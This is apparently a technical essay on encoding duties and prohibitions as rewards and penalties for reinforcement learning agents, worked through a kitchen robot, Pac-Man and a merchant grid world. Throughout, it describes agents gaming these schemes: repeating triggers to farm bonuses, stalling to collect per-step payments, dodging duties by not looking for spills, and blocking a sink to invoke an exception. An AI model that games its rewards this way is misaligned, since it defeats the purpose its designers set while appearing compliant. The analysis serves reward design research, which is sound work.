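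Some penalties are zero by definition when the agent does nothing. An impact penalty penalizes an agent for side effects, measured against a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind, partly to ensure that inaction incurs no penalty. Such a baseline gives absurd results for driving. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent then incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. By the same logic, it incurs none for letting the car crash. A baseline of following the road would avoid this, but it is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

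Costs are non-negative only by convention. Roy, Girgis and colleagues define a constrained MDP in which costs can be any real number. If washing a contaminated board had a cost of −1, a robot would get a lower total cost by washing it than by waiting. But a negative cost is a reward, so this change turns the penalty into a bonus.

Doing nothing can also fulfill some duties. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a special pellet. Neufeld and colleagues gave their Pac-Man agents a duty, among other norms, to skip a turn after eating a ghost. Agents trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, never breached this duty in testing. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, breached it about three times per thousand games, although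 they ate about 1.1 ghosts per game. Doing nothing therefore breaches only duties that require the agent to change something, such as washing a board.

It also holds only once the duty has been triggered. As Neufeld and colleagues note, an agent counts as complying with a conditional norm as long as its trigger is false. A kitchen robot that never touches chicken complies with the washing duty without ever washing. The merchant could not avoid its duty this way because it started each episode at home, where the duty arose.

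### Restating duties as bans

The main objection to the argument is that obligations and prohibitions are interdefinable. Forbidding α means requiring not-α, and requiring α means forbidding not-α. Neufeld and colleagues define prohibitions this way, use the word "obligations" for both, and penalize violations of both in the same way. Oldenburg and Tan call the distinction "not fundamental". On this view, "Wash the board within three steps" is a ban on reaching the end of the third step with the board unwashed.

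The objection is logically correct, but the negation has to apply to the right thing. Roy, Girgis and colleagues use costs that are 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. To require the behaviour instead of forbidding it, they replace the cost I with 1 − I. This works for one of their requirements, that the agent look at a marker at least 90% of the time, because each step counts separately. It does not work for washing. A ban on washing puts a cost of 1 on every step with a wash, so inverting it puts a cost of 1 on every step without one. The well-behaved episode *chicken, serve, wash, dock* and the vegetarian episode then both have a cost of 3. To avoid all costs, the robot would have to wash at every step.

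The designer must instead forbid a whole stretch of behaviour, as the step-counting breach formula does. This requires a clock, a record of the trigger and a deadline that is sure to arrive.

A designer can easily provide a clock when time passes in steps, as in the kitchen example, or when the environment supplies a signal such as sunset. The trigger is recorded if the event detector is reliable and the state includes the reward machine's state. The designer has some control over the clock and the record of the trigger, but whether the deadline arrives may depend on the agent.

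The merchant's deadline was sunset, which came whether or not the merchant moved. If the episodes had timed out before sunset, the merchant could have kept circling without breaching either norm. In Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues used a deadline that depends on the agent, requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. An agent whose score stays below 100 has not breached this duty, even if it never eats a ghost.

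The results of an experiment that combined the duty to eat a ghost with a lower-ranked ban on eating ghosts suggest that this matters in practice. The DQN agents breached the duty in about 41% of games and ate an average of only 0.09 ghosts per game, so they fulfilled it in at most 9% of games. At least half of the games therefore ended with the duty neither fulfilled nor breached. These agents won only 18% of their games, with an average score of 44. It is unclear from these figures whether they had learned to keep their scores below 100 or simply lost early, but the penalty for neglecting the duty did not apply in either case. The PPO agents breached the duty far less often, in about 4% of games.

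Even with a reliable deadline, a penalty for an omission may be harder to learn from than a penalty for an act. Pac-Man is penalized for eating a ghost as soon as he eats it, but the penalty for not eating one comes when the score reaches 100, perhaps on a step where he eats another pellet. The agent then has to connect the penalty with many earlier choices. When the agents learned from images of the game, training failed whenever the norms combined this duty with the ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between the omission and its penalty.

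The ban was also easier to learn when each norm applied alone and the agents received a description of the game instead of images. The DQN agents committed over 99% fewer breaches of the ban than agents without norms after 2.5 million training steps, but only 81% fewer breaches of the duty after 20 million. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from how the penalties work. To eat a ghost, Pac-Man must find a special pellet and then catch a ghost that wanders at random, whereas to obey the ban it only has to leave ghosts alone. A fairer test would compare a ban and a duty that take equal effort.

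### Logic, the environment and habit

Two of the differences between prohibitions and duties are logical. First, if waiting is always possible and every prohibition concerns an act, the robot can satisfy all its prohibitions at once by waiting, so they never conflict. Duties can conflict, for example when the robot must wash the board and stir a sauce on the same last step and so has to breach one duty. Second, in an ongoing process, an omission doesn't become a breach at any particular moment unless the designer sets a deadline.

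Most of the remaining difference between prohibitions and obligations depends on what happens when the agent does nothing and on how much of the past the rule refers to. These two features vary independently, as the following rules show for a robot that cuts chicken with gloves on and then does nothing but wait.

| Rule | What the program must know to detect a breach | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
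| Do not drop the knife | the current step | compliance |
| Wear gloves whenever you handle raw chicken | the current step | compliance |
| Do not cut salad on the board between chicken and washing | the current step and whether a wash is due | compliance |
| Do not let the pot on the lit burner boil over | the current step | breach when it boils over |
| Wash the board within three steps of cutting chicken | the current step and the number of steps left | breach after step 4 |

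The glove rule is an obligation, but a penalty can express it as easily as it can express the ban on dropping the knife. The pot rule is a prohibition, but as with the washing duty, an agent can't satisfy it by doing nothing. Penalties are therefore easiest to write for rules that a program can check one step at a time, and they produce inactive agents when doing nothing satisfies every listed rule. Many prohibitions can be both checked one step at a time and satisfied by doing nothing, which is why the argument seems to be about prohibitions as such.

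Modelling habits strengthen this impression. Oldenburg and Tan found it more natural to write some norms as prohibitions and others as obligations, and handled the two differently. Their prohibitions have no trigger, so an agent can plan around them with a reward that depends only on the current transition. Their obligations have a trigger and a time limit. When one comes into force, the agent switches to a separate planning mode, and it keeps a queue of obligations still to discharge. A prohibition with a trigger, such as the salad rule, would also have needed memory in their system. Neufeld and colleagues found only two earlier methods that applied comparable norms to agents with deep neural networks, and both could handle only maintenance obligations, the class that includes most prohibitions.

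A designer can check a list of penalties for this bias by calculating the total penalty for a robot that only waits. The designer has to repeat the calculation from several starting states, because a robot that waits from the beginning never triggers the duty to wash. If waiting incurs no penalty even right after the robot has cut chicken, the list does not yet include that duty.

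## Bonuses for compliance, and agents that collect them

If a list of penalties gives the robot no reason to wash the board, the designer can try rewarding it for washing instead. The robot can receive this bonus each time it discharges the duty, at every step on which it complies, or once at the end of an episode of full compliance. The details matter because the robot may collect the bonus in ways the designer did not intend.

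### Paying at each discharge

The kitchen machine gives a bonus of b for each discharge. Washing the board then earns 8 + b in total, while docking with a dirty board earns 10, so the robot washes only if b is more than 2.

After the wash, the robot can touch the chicken again. This costs 1 point and triggers a new duty, and discharging that duty adds −2 + b points. Each round adds b − 3 points, so if b is more than 3, the robot gains from every round and has no reason to stop.

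| Bonus b | Cook chicken and dock at once | Cook chicken, wash and dock | Cook chicken, wash, touch chicken, wash again and dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

With b = 4 and a limit of 100 steps, the robot has time for 48 extra rounds and earns 60 points instead of 12. Its compliance record looks excellent because it discharges 49 duties and breaches none.

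The bonus therefore has to be between 2 and 3 points. In general, it must be more than the agent loses by discharging the duty, but less than it loses by triggering the duty again and discharging it. The width of this range equals the number of points lost by triggering the duty, which is 1 here. If the agent lost no points by touching the chicken, no bonus would work.

The range can also disappear when the number of points lost by discharging the duty varies. Suppose washing loses the robot between 1 and 3 points, depending on how greasy the board is. The bonus must exceed 3 to make the robot wash the greasiest boards, but with any bonus above 2, the robot gains points by touching chicken again when washing loses it only 1.

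Whether a bonus works also depends on how the machine counts duties. The kitchen machine gives one bonus per wash, however often the robot has touched chicken since the last wash. If the designer instead treats each touch as a separate duty, as Shams and colleagues do, and gives a bonus of b for each, the robot loses 1 point for a second touch before the wash but receives another b. It gains from the extra touch whenever b is above 1, so again no bonus works.

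Even a bonus within the range affects what the robot cooks. Any bonus large enough to make the robot wash offsets all the points it loses by washing, so the robot chooses its meals as if washing lost it no points. If the vegetarian meal earned 9 points, it would be better than cooking chicken and then washing, which earns 8 points without the bonus. But with b = 2.5, the robot would still cook chicken, because chicken followed by a wash would earn 10.5 points.

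Reward loops like this are an old problem. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent earned extra reward for moving towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while riding away.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to extra rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

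F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, these payments add up to zero around any loop, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

Potential-based rewards cannot make the robot wash, however, because they leave the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the potential is −b while a wash is due and 0 otherwise, including after the robot docks. Touching chicken then subtracts b from the robot's total, and either washing or docking with a dirty board adds it back. The totals are again 8 for washing and 10 for docking at once. Withholding the b points when the robot docks with a dirty board would be a different encoding, a deposit. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics use simpler, direct bonuses, which lack the protection against loops that potential-based rewards provide.

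### Paying for every compliant step

The restraining bolt is named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. De Giacomo and colleagues designed it so that an authority can impose rules on a learning agent without knowing how the agent works inside. The bolt has its own sensors, which may detect things the agent cannot. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but cannot tell the guests apart or remember who has had what. The bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and received items, and rewards the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The bolt gives the robot only this extra reward and the state of the automaton that tracks the rule. In a simulation with two guests, this was enough for the robot to learn the task.

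The bolt normally gives its reward on every step on which its formula is true, but the designer can delay the reward by including a label for the end of the episode in the formula. In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues also ended each episode as soon as the formula became true, so the agent could not keep collecting the reward. Ending the episode this way suits tasks that have a finish, but a standing rule such as "whenever you cut chicken, wash the board before the timer rings" is already true on the first step, so the episode would end before the robot had cooked anything.

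An agent complies with a conditional rule whenever the rule's trigger is absent. Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent rewarded for compliance therefore earns the reward on every step when the rule is not in force, without doing anything the rule requires. In their experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of these rewards and got stuck in cycles.

They illustrate the problem with a small version of their merchant environment, which has one dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A rule forbids it to extract wood from trees, and the bolt pays r for each compliant step. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, under attack from bandits, and could follow any of three policies:

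- **Comply:** fight its way out, extract only ore and sell it. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Breach:** fight its way out, extract both ore and wood and sell them. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall:** stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts the damage reaches its maximum and the merchant loses 50 points. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

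Complying is better than breaching the rule if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

and better than stalling if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With γ = 0.9, r must be more than 103.14 and less than 59.99, which is impossible. The values of the three policies show what the merchant does instead:

| Payment r | Comply | Breach | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | 435.9 | 386.8 | breach |
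| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | 625.0 | stall |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | 863.2 | stall |

The result depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the limits become 76.2 and 123.3, so some payments would work. Neufeld and colleagues consider changing γ but point out that the designer may already have tuned it to help the agent learn its main task. A lower γ would also weaken duties with distant deadlines.

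The calculation also assumes that the payments resume after a breach, since it subtracts only one payment from the value of the breach policy. Taken literally, "always" means that one breach makes the formula false for the rest of the episode. The merchant would then lose all later payments, and complying would be better than breaching for any r above 22.01. This seems to leave a usable range for r between 22.01 and 59.99.

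But the merchant may have a fourth option of staying with the bandits for a while, then fighting its way out and complying. If it can still fight its way out after a failed escape, delaying by one step is profitable for any r above 21.6, so the range is still empty, but only just. With γ = 0.8 and bonuses that resume after a breach, the same option narrows the range to between 76.2 and 79.6.

The merchant's rule is a prohibition, but the problem also affects conditional duties. If the rule told the merchant to water every tree it passed, it could still earn r per step by staying with the bandits and never reaching the tree. The general result holds for every conditional rule, including a duty with a deadline. In the kitchen, the agent keeps collecting payments while a wash is due because the deadline has not yet passed.

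Waiting carries no penalty in the kitchen and rewards are undiscounted, so any positive bonus per step keeps the robot there until time runs out. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, the bonus r is 0.1 and a breach ends the bonuses permanently. Cooking chicken, washing the board and then waiting until the end earns 8 + 10 = 18 points, while docking at once with a dirty board earns 10.3. The robot therefore washes the board, as the designer wanted, but then stands idle for 97 steps. That may be acceptable if nobody needs the robot for anything else.

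In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues called this tendency "procrastination". They wrote that a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang is also prone to it, because it rewards a neural-network agent for complying with a temporal formula. The normative restraining bolts developed by Neufeld and colleagues penalize violations instead. As they explained in 2025, this means the agent earns no reward for compliance while no norm is in force.

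Restricting the bonuses to steps on which a duty is pending removes the reward for avoiding chicken, but it gives the robot a reason to keep the duty pending for as long as possible. The robot also collects the same bonuses whether it washes on the last permitted step or lets the deadline pass, so it saves 2 points by not washing.

### Paying once for full compliance

A single bonus for complying with every norm gives the agent no reason to repeat a duty. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, used such a bonus to train a simulated robot, Robby, to shop. They describe the rules of a shop as an institution, which is a set of norms and the roles, actions and objects they mention. Robby has to pick up a battery and then pay at the cash register. At any time, each norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral (neither fulfilled nor violated).

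Robby earns 1 point when all the norms are fulfilled, which ends the episode, and loses 0.0001 points on every step. It cannot earn the point by standing still, because a norm that requires an action stays neutral until Robby performs that action.

The drawback is that the reward is sparse, because Robby gets no credit for a shopping trip that is only partly right. Robby learned the task in a shop with three items, but with 13 items it succeeded in only one of ten training runs. Almost all runs succeeded when the researchers reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39, mainly by leaving out details of objects that the norms do not concern. In the kitchen, the problem would grow with the number of duties. With ten chicken meals a day, washing nine of the ten boards would earn no more of the reward than washing none, so a robot that washes each board with a probability of one half would get the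 reward on only one day in 1,024.

The usual alternative is to reward compliance with each norm separately. Tomic and colleagues tested this on a harder task with two more norms, which required Robby to leave through the door and to do so after paying. Each of the five norms was worth 0.2 points, and fulfilling all of them still earned the extra point.

Partial credit can lead the agent to settle for partial compliance. If Robby paid first and picked up the battery afterwards, it would break one norm but could still collect 0.8 points for the other four. Tomic and colleagues warn that an agent can get stuck in such behaviour, so they tried either stopping all further rewards after a violation or ending the episode there. When they ended the episode, they also deducted the step costs for the remaining time, so Robby could not avoid those costs by breaking a norm early.

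Both remedies helped even with the full 162 inputs, although some runs did not reach a near-optimal policy within four million training steps. The researchers did not test the single bonus on the five-norm task, so the comparison is between different tasks, but separate bonuses did better even though their task was harder.

If the rewards stop after a breach, the agent earns nothing for fulfilling duties that continue or arise later. A kitchen robot that missed one deadline would get no reward for disinfecting that board or washing the next one.

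Robby's norms are also unconditional, since it always has to shop. For a conditional duty, the designer must decide whether an episode in which the duty never arises earns the bonus. If the robot must discharge a duty to earn the bonus, a vegetarian meal earns nothing extra and the robot has a new reason to cook chicken. Suppose instead that the robot receives B points at the end of any episode with no breached or pending duty. Cooking chicken and washing the board then earns 8 + B, the vegetarian meal earns 6 + B, and leaving the board dirty earns 10 whether the robot docks at once or lets the deadline pass.

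Any B above 2 now makes washing optimal, however large. Touching chicken and washing again loses 3 points without increasing the bonus, and staying longer earns nothing, so this bonus works in the one-meal kitchen. It ranks the four behaviours the same way a penalty of B for a dirty board would, because adding B to every behaviour that doesn't leave the board dirty creates the same differences in reward as subtracting B from those that do.

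With several duties, the bonus B has to exceed the points the robot loses by fulfilling all of them. On a ten-meal day, the robot earns 100 points if it washes no boards and 80 + B if it washes every board, so B must exceed 20. If the robot accidentally misses one deadline, it loses the bonus for the day and saves 2 points on each further board it leaves dirty.

### Limiting the number of payments

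A designer who prefers to give the bonus at each discharge can limit how often the robot receives it. If the machine gives the bonus only once per episode, any b above 2 works for a single meal, because a second wash would bring no further bonus. On a ten-meal day, however, the robot would wash one board and leave the other nine dirty.

A cap on bonuses matches the number of duties only if the designer knows that number in advance. A cap of ten would cover all ten meals, but with b = 4 and only four orders, the robot would touch chicken six more times to collect the remaining bonuses, gaining 1 point each time. With twelve orders, it would leave two boards dirty.

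### When a bonus is sound

Giving the agent a bonus each time it fulfills a duty is sound if the bonus exceeds the reward it loses by doing so and the agent cannot influence the trigger. The coffee robot of Bacchus and colleagues is close to this case because it cannot request coffee itself. It might still influence how many requests it receives, for example by serving cups so small that people soon ask for more.

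The robot could also stay on duty longer to receive more requests. If a request arrives on one step in ten and each delivery earns a net 0.5 points, waiting earns an average of 0.05 points per step. The robot then has no reason to dock unless the penalty for waiting is larger than that. To prevent this, the designer has to control the episode length as well as the trigger.

If the agent can cause the trigger, the bonus is sound only when the agent loses more reward by causing it than it gains by fulfilling the resulting duty. In the one-meal kitchen, b must therefore stay below 3. The loss includes the reward the robot could have earned by using the time differently, so the right bonus can change during the day.

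Suppose chicken orders keep arriving throughout a long shift, and each meal uses a fresh board. Cooking without washing takes two steps and earns 10 points, or 5 per step. Cooking and washing takes three steps and earns 8 + b, so b must exceed 7 to make washing worth the time. Touching chicken again and washing takes two steps and earns b − 3, which is less per step than cooking and washing if b is below 25. A bonus between 7 and 25 therefore works while orders keep arriving. When they stop, any bonus above 3 makes it profitable to touch chicken again, so no fixed bonus works in both situations.

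## Penalties for neglect, and agents that avoid taking on duties

If the designer penalizes the robot for breaching a duty instead of rewarding it for discharging one, the robot has no reason to touch chicken again, because each new duty can only lose it points. It also gains nothing by standing idle, unlike an agent that gets a bonus for every compliant step. But a robot that expects to lose points on a duty may avoid the event that triggers it.

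The examples below assume that docking with a pending duty brings the same penalty p as missing the deadline, since the robot could otherwise avoid the penalty by docking early. Cooking chicken and leaving the board dirty scores 10 − p, and cooking chicken and washing the board scores 8, so washing the board is better if p is above 2.

### Normative restraining bolts

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues inverted the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues. Their normative restraining bolt pairs the breach formula of each norm i with a penalty rᵢ. At every step the agent receives

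R(s, a) − (the sum of rᵢ over all norms whose breach formula is true at that step)

The bolt also needs the automaton reset described earlier. Without it, an agent that had breached a norm once would receive the penalty at every remaining step. A second breach would add no further penalty, so the agent would have no incentive to avoid one.

Suppose the tap fails during the first wash of the ten-meal day, with a penalty of 5, and the robot misses the deadline. With the reset, the robot still washes the other nine boards, because neglecting a board loses 5 points and saves only 2. Without the reset, the penalties continue even if the robot washes a board. Each wash loses 2 points and takes a step, which brings another penalty of 5. The robot also has no reason to cook, because a chicken meal takes two steps and the penalties for those steps cancel the 10 points the meal earns.

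A machine that applied the penalty only once per day would also fail, because the robot could leave all ten boards dirty and earn 100 − 5 = 95 points, compared with 80 for washing them all.

### The merchant's penalties

Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolt on their simulated merchant, which can end a bandit attack by fighting or by unloading its goods and handing them over. Without any norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous areas.

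In one case study, once the merchant left home, it had to reach the market before sunset or receive a penalty of 50. After 5,000 training episodes, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

Another case study combined a ban with a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload its goods when bandits attacked it there. The researchers forced it to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. It entered, unloaded its goods as required, and stayed out of a second dangerous area, even though the route through it offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, because it would have been punished either way.

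A penalty of only 5 was probably enough to make the merchant obey the ban and give up resources, because entering the second area would also have lost the merchant either its goods or a further 120 points.

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article for general readers, they call this method unwieldy, especially when norms conflict. The results come from one small grid and show the path the trained merchant took. They show that suitable penalties exist for these norms, but give little evidence of how hard such penalties would be to find in a larger environment.

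### A single charge or a late fee

When a duty has a deadline, the reset means the agent is penalized only once for missing it. If the kitchen robot hasn't washed the board by the end of step 4, it loses p points and the machine no longer records a pending duty. Washing the board after that would lose the robot another 2 points and gain it nothing, so it leaves the board dirty.

If the designer wants the robot to wash the board even after the deadline, they can add a machine state called *overdue*, which applies a penalty at every step until the robot washes. Suppose the robot cannot dock before its shift ends, and it loses 0.5 points for each step from step 4 onward that ends with the board still dirty. The robot loses 2 points if it washes in time, 2.5 if it washes at step 5, and 0.5 for every remaining step if it never washes. It therefore washes in time, and if something delays it, it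 still has a reason to wash.

Like any penalty for delay, the fee stops working near the end of the shift, here when fewer than four charged steps are left. A single charge of 3 avoids this problem if the deadline falls within the shift. The designer can combine the two, using a charge of 3 at the deadline to make the robot wash boards on time and a fee afterwards to make it wash boards that are already late.

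In a process that never ends, a late fee has an all-or-nothing effect if the agent discounts later rewards. Let c be the points the robot loses by washing and f the fee per step. Postponing the wash by one step gains the robot (1 − γ)c from discounting and loses it f. With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the gain is 0.2. The robot therefore washes the overdue board at once if the fee is above 0.2, but never washes it if the fee is below 0.2, because postponing again is better at every step.

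Penalizing every step of lateness also makes the total penalty reflect the number of late steps rather than the number of neglected duties. One board that stays dirty for ten steps incurs as many penalties as ten boards that each stay dirty for one step.

Small details of the labels can accidentally turn a single penalty into repeated penalties. In the merchant's environment, the label *sundown* stays true all night. If the merchant stood at home after dark, each step there would trigger the duty to reach the market and immediately breach it, and the reset would allow a new penalty every time. This cannot happen in the 2024 study once the merchant has left home, because it cannot turn back.

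### Calculating the penalties from a ranking

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial and error with the ordered normative restraining bolt, in which the designer ranks the norms by importance and a program calculates the penalties.

Each norm becomes a separate objective. At every step, the agent receives the task reward and a number for each norm, which is −1 if the agent has just breached that norm and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies each norm's number by a penalty weight rᵢ and adds the results to the task reward. The aim is to find the smallest weights that make the agent follow the ranking.

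The calculation starts with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until it has the best achievable value of each state. The convex hull version keeps a set of lists of values for each state, one for every policy that would be optimal under some choice of weights. The program then picks the policy with the fewest breaches of the top-ranked norm as the target policy π*. If several policies tie, it compares them on the second norm, and so on down the ranking.

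A linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints, then finds the weights:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set

Here V(π) is the list of values for policy π, w is the list of weights (the task reward has weight 1), and ε is a small positive margin.

The kitchen example has only one norm. Washing the board gives 0 breaches and 8 points, leaving it dirty gives 1 breach and 10 points, and the vegetarian meal gives 0 breaches and 6 points. Leaving the board dirty is optimal if the penalty r is below 2, and washing it is optimal if r is above 2. The vegetarian meal is never optimal, so the algorithm drops it. Washing is the target policy, and the constraint 8 ≥ 10 − r + ε gives a minimum penalty of 2 + ε.

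The researchers used this calculation in the experiment described earlier, in which the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset ranked above the ban on dangerous areas. The program returned penalties of 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area.

The more important norm has the smaller penalty here, probably because the merchant already earns rewards by selling its goods at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while the other penalty has to outweigh the reward from resources beyond the second dangerous area. The size of a penalty therefore reflects how much reward the agent gives up by complying, and a designer who set penalties by importance alone would get them wrong.

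For the contrary-to-duty pair, the program returned penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, so the 5 and 120 that the researchers had chosen by hand were about three-quarters higher than necessary. The ban on dangerous areas needs a penalty of 57.5 in one set of norms and 2.9 in another, so the designer cannot assume that a penalty calculated for one set will work in another.

The ordered bolt also lets the designer switch norms on and off, because the agent learns separate value estimates for each one. In a third case study, the merchant would lose 88.1 points for taking wood from a tree. After 15 steps, an exception allowed it to take wood if it was carrying none. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and then obeyed the ban again. Switching a norm on or off may require solving the linear program again, but it does not require repeating the convex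 hull calculation.

The convex hull calculation can be very slow. For the conflict between the market and the dangerous areas, computing the weights took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory, on a map small enough to fit in a figure. In the worst case, the number of policies to keep equals the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, including the automata's states. For the kitchen, with 6 actions and 16 pairs of visible state and machine state, the limit is 6¹⁶, about 2.8 trillion. Neufeld and colleagues say the method requires a lot of computation and name deep reinforcement learning, which replaces tables of values with neural networks, as the next step.

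### What the guarantee covers

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if some policy is optimal for every norm at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of breaches of each norm:

E[n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + …]

Here nₜ is 1 if the agent breaches the norm at step t and 0 otherwise. When norms conflict, the calculated penalties instead make the agent minimise this number for the top-ranked norm first and then for each lower norm in turn.

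Because of the discounting, the policy with the lowest sum may not have the fewest breaches. With γ = 0.9, one breach now counts as 1, while two breaches 10 and 11 steps from now count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, so the agent would choose the two later breaches.

Minimising breaches is also different from discharging as many duties as possible. A robot that always cooks vegetarian has no breaches and discharges no duties. A robot that cooks chicken and washes the board every time also has no breaches, but it discharges a duty at every meal. Both satisfy the guarantee equally well, and only the task reward favours the second robot.

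Even a small risk of failure breaks this tie. Suppose the tap fails in 1% of washes, with no time to try again. Cooking chicken now leads to 0.01 expected breaches and cooking vegetarian leads to none, so the ranking makes the vegetarian meal the target. The linear program then returns a penalty just above 200, because at exactly 200 the two meals would score the same (8 − 0.01 × 200 = 6). This is what the designer asked for, but it means the robot will never cook chicken, no matter how carefully it would have washed the board.

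The self-driving car that never leaves its garage has the same problem. Neufeld et al. (2026) respond by relaxing the strict ranking in their later method.

### Avoiding the trigger

The robot may avoid cooking chicken even if it can always wash the board successfully. Suppose it loses 5 points instead of 2 for washing, perhaps because the water takes a long time to heat. Cooking chicken and washing the board then earns 5 points, while the vegetarian meal still earns 6.

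| Penalty p | Cook chicken and leave the board dirty | Cook chicken and wash | Cook vegetarian | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | leave the board dirty |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | cook vegetarian |
| 100 | −90 | 5 | 6 | cook vegetarian |

Penalizing neglect cannot make the robot cook chicken and wash the board, however large the penalty. The penalty lowers the score for neglect but does not change the other two scores, and the vegetarian meal scores higher than cooking chicken and washing the board. A penalty can make an agent discharge a duty only if taking on the duty and discharging it scores higher than avoiding the duty.

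The designer could add a small bonus of 1.5 points for washing. With a penalty of 4, cooking chicken and washing then earns 6.5 points, and the other two behaviours earn 6 each. The robot would not touch chicken a second time to earn the bonus again, because it would lose 1 point for the touch and 5 for the wash and gain only 1.5. But if the 5 points accurately reflect the time and hot water that a wash takes, the vegetarian meal is the better choice and the bonus makes the robot waste both.

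### Prudence and evasion

A careful person would often avoid a trigger. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, discusses a self-driving car that turns into a one-way street leading to a private road. The car may not enter the private road and may not reverse, so it must break one of these rules. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock. The car could have avoided it by choosing another route.

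Whether an agent can learn such foresight depends on where the designer puts the norms. Neufeld's example comes from a criticism of "normative supervisors", programs that check a trained agent's actions and block forbidden ones. An agent supervised this way did not consider the norms when it planned its route, so it can't learn to stay away from the one-way street, whereas an agent that receives penalties during training can. The merchant that stayed out of the second dangerous area also avoided the trigger for a duty, because bandits could not attack it there and oblige it to give up its goods.

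In other cases, avoiding the trigger defeats the purpose of the duty. Suppose the robot must clean up any spill it detects on the floor. It loses no points for checking the floor and 3 points for cleaning up a spill, and one meal in five leaves a spill. A robot that checks the floor after every meal and cleans up each spill loses an average of 0.6 points per meal. It can avoid this loss without breaching the duty by keeping its camera pointed at the ceiling, but then the spills stay on the floor. Raising the penalty for neglected spills does not help, because the penalty applies only to spills the robot has detected.

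The designer can distinguish prudence from evasion by comparing the outcome when the agent avoids the trigger with the outcome when it fulfills the duty. If the robot cooks a vegetarian meal, nobody can catch anything from the cutting board, so avoiding the trigger serves the purpose of the washing duty as well as washing the board would. If the robot avoids looking at the floor, someone can still slip. The cases differ because cutting chicken creates the hazard, whereas detecting a spill only reveals one that already exists.

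The designer can fix the second case by choosing a different trigger. If a separate floor sensor reports spills, the spill itself can trigger the duty, whether or not the robot looks. Without such a sensor, the designer can add a duty to inspect the floor after every meal. If the penalty for leaving a detected spill is above 3, any penalty above 0.6 for skipping the inspection makes the robot look. The robot can still avoid both duties by not serving a meal, but it then gives up the reward for that meal.

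Some duties arise from events that are valuable. If the robot has to deliver each order it accepts within ten steps, it may start to decline orders. Declining an order breaches no duty and creates no hazard, but customers don't get their food. A penalty for late delivery cannot account for that loss, so the task reward has to be high enough to make accepting orders worthwhile.

### Escaping a duty through an exception

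An agent can also escape a norm that already applies by bringing about an exception. Suppose the washing duty lapses if the sink is blocked. The robot cuts chicken, serves it, blocks the sink with a cloth and docks. It earns 10 points with no recorded breach, the same as a robot that cooked a vegetarian meal, but it leaves a contaminated board behind.

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour norm avoidance, in which the agent follows the formal rules but circumvents their purpose. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), develops the idea further. One of its examples is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some attributed to people wanting an excuse to go outside. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with walking a dog that someone wanted anyway. He also thinks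 that people have a right to adopt a dog even as an excuse, but that artificial agents have no such rights and should meet a higher standard.

In the thesis, an action that goes against a norm is non-compliant, even if an exception "defeats" the norm. It is a violation, or breach, only if no exception has defeated the norm. Leaving the board dirty while the sink is blocked is therefore non-compliant but not a breach.

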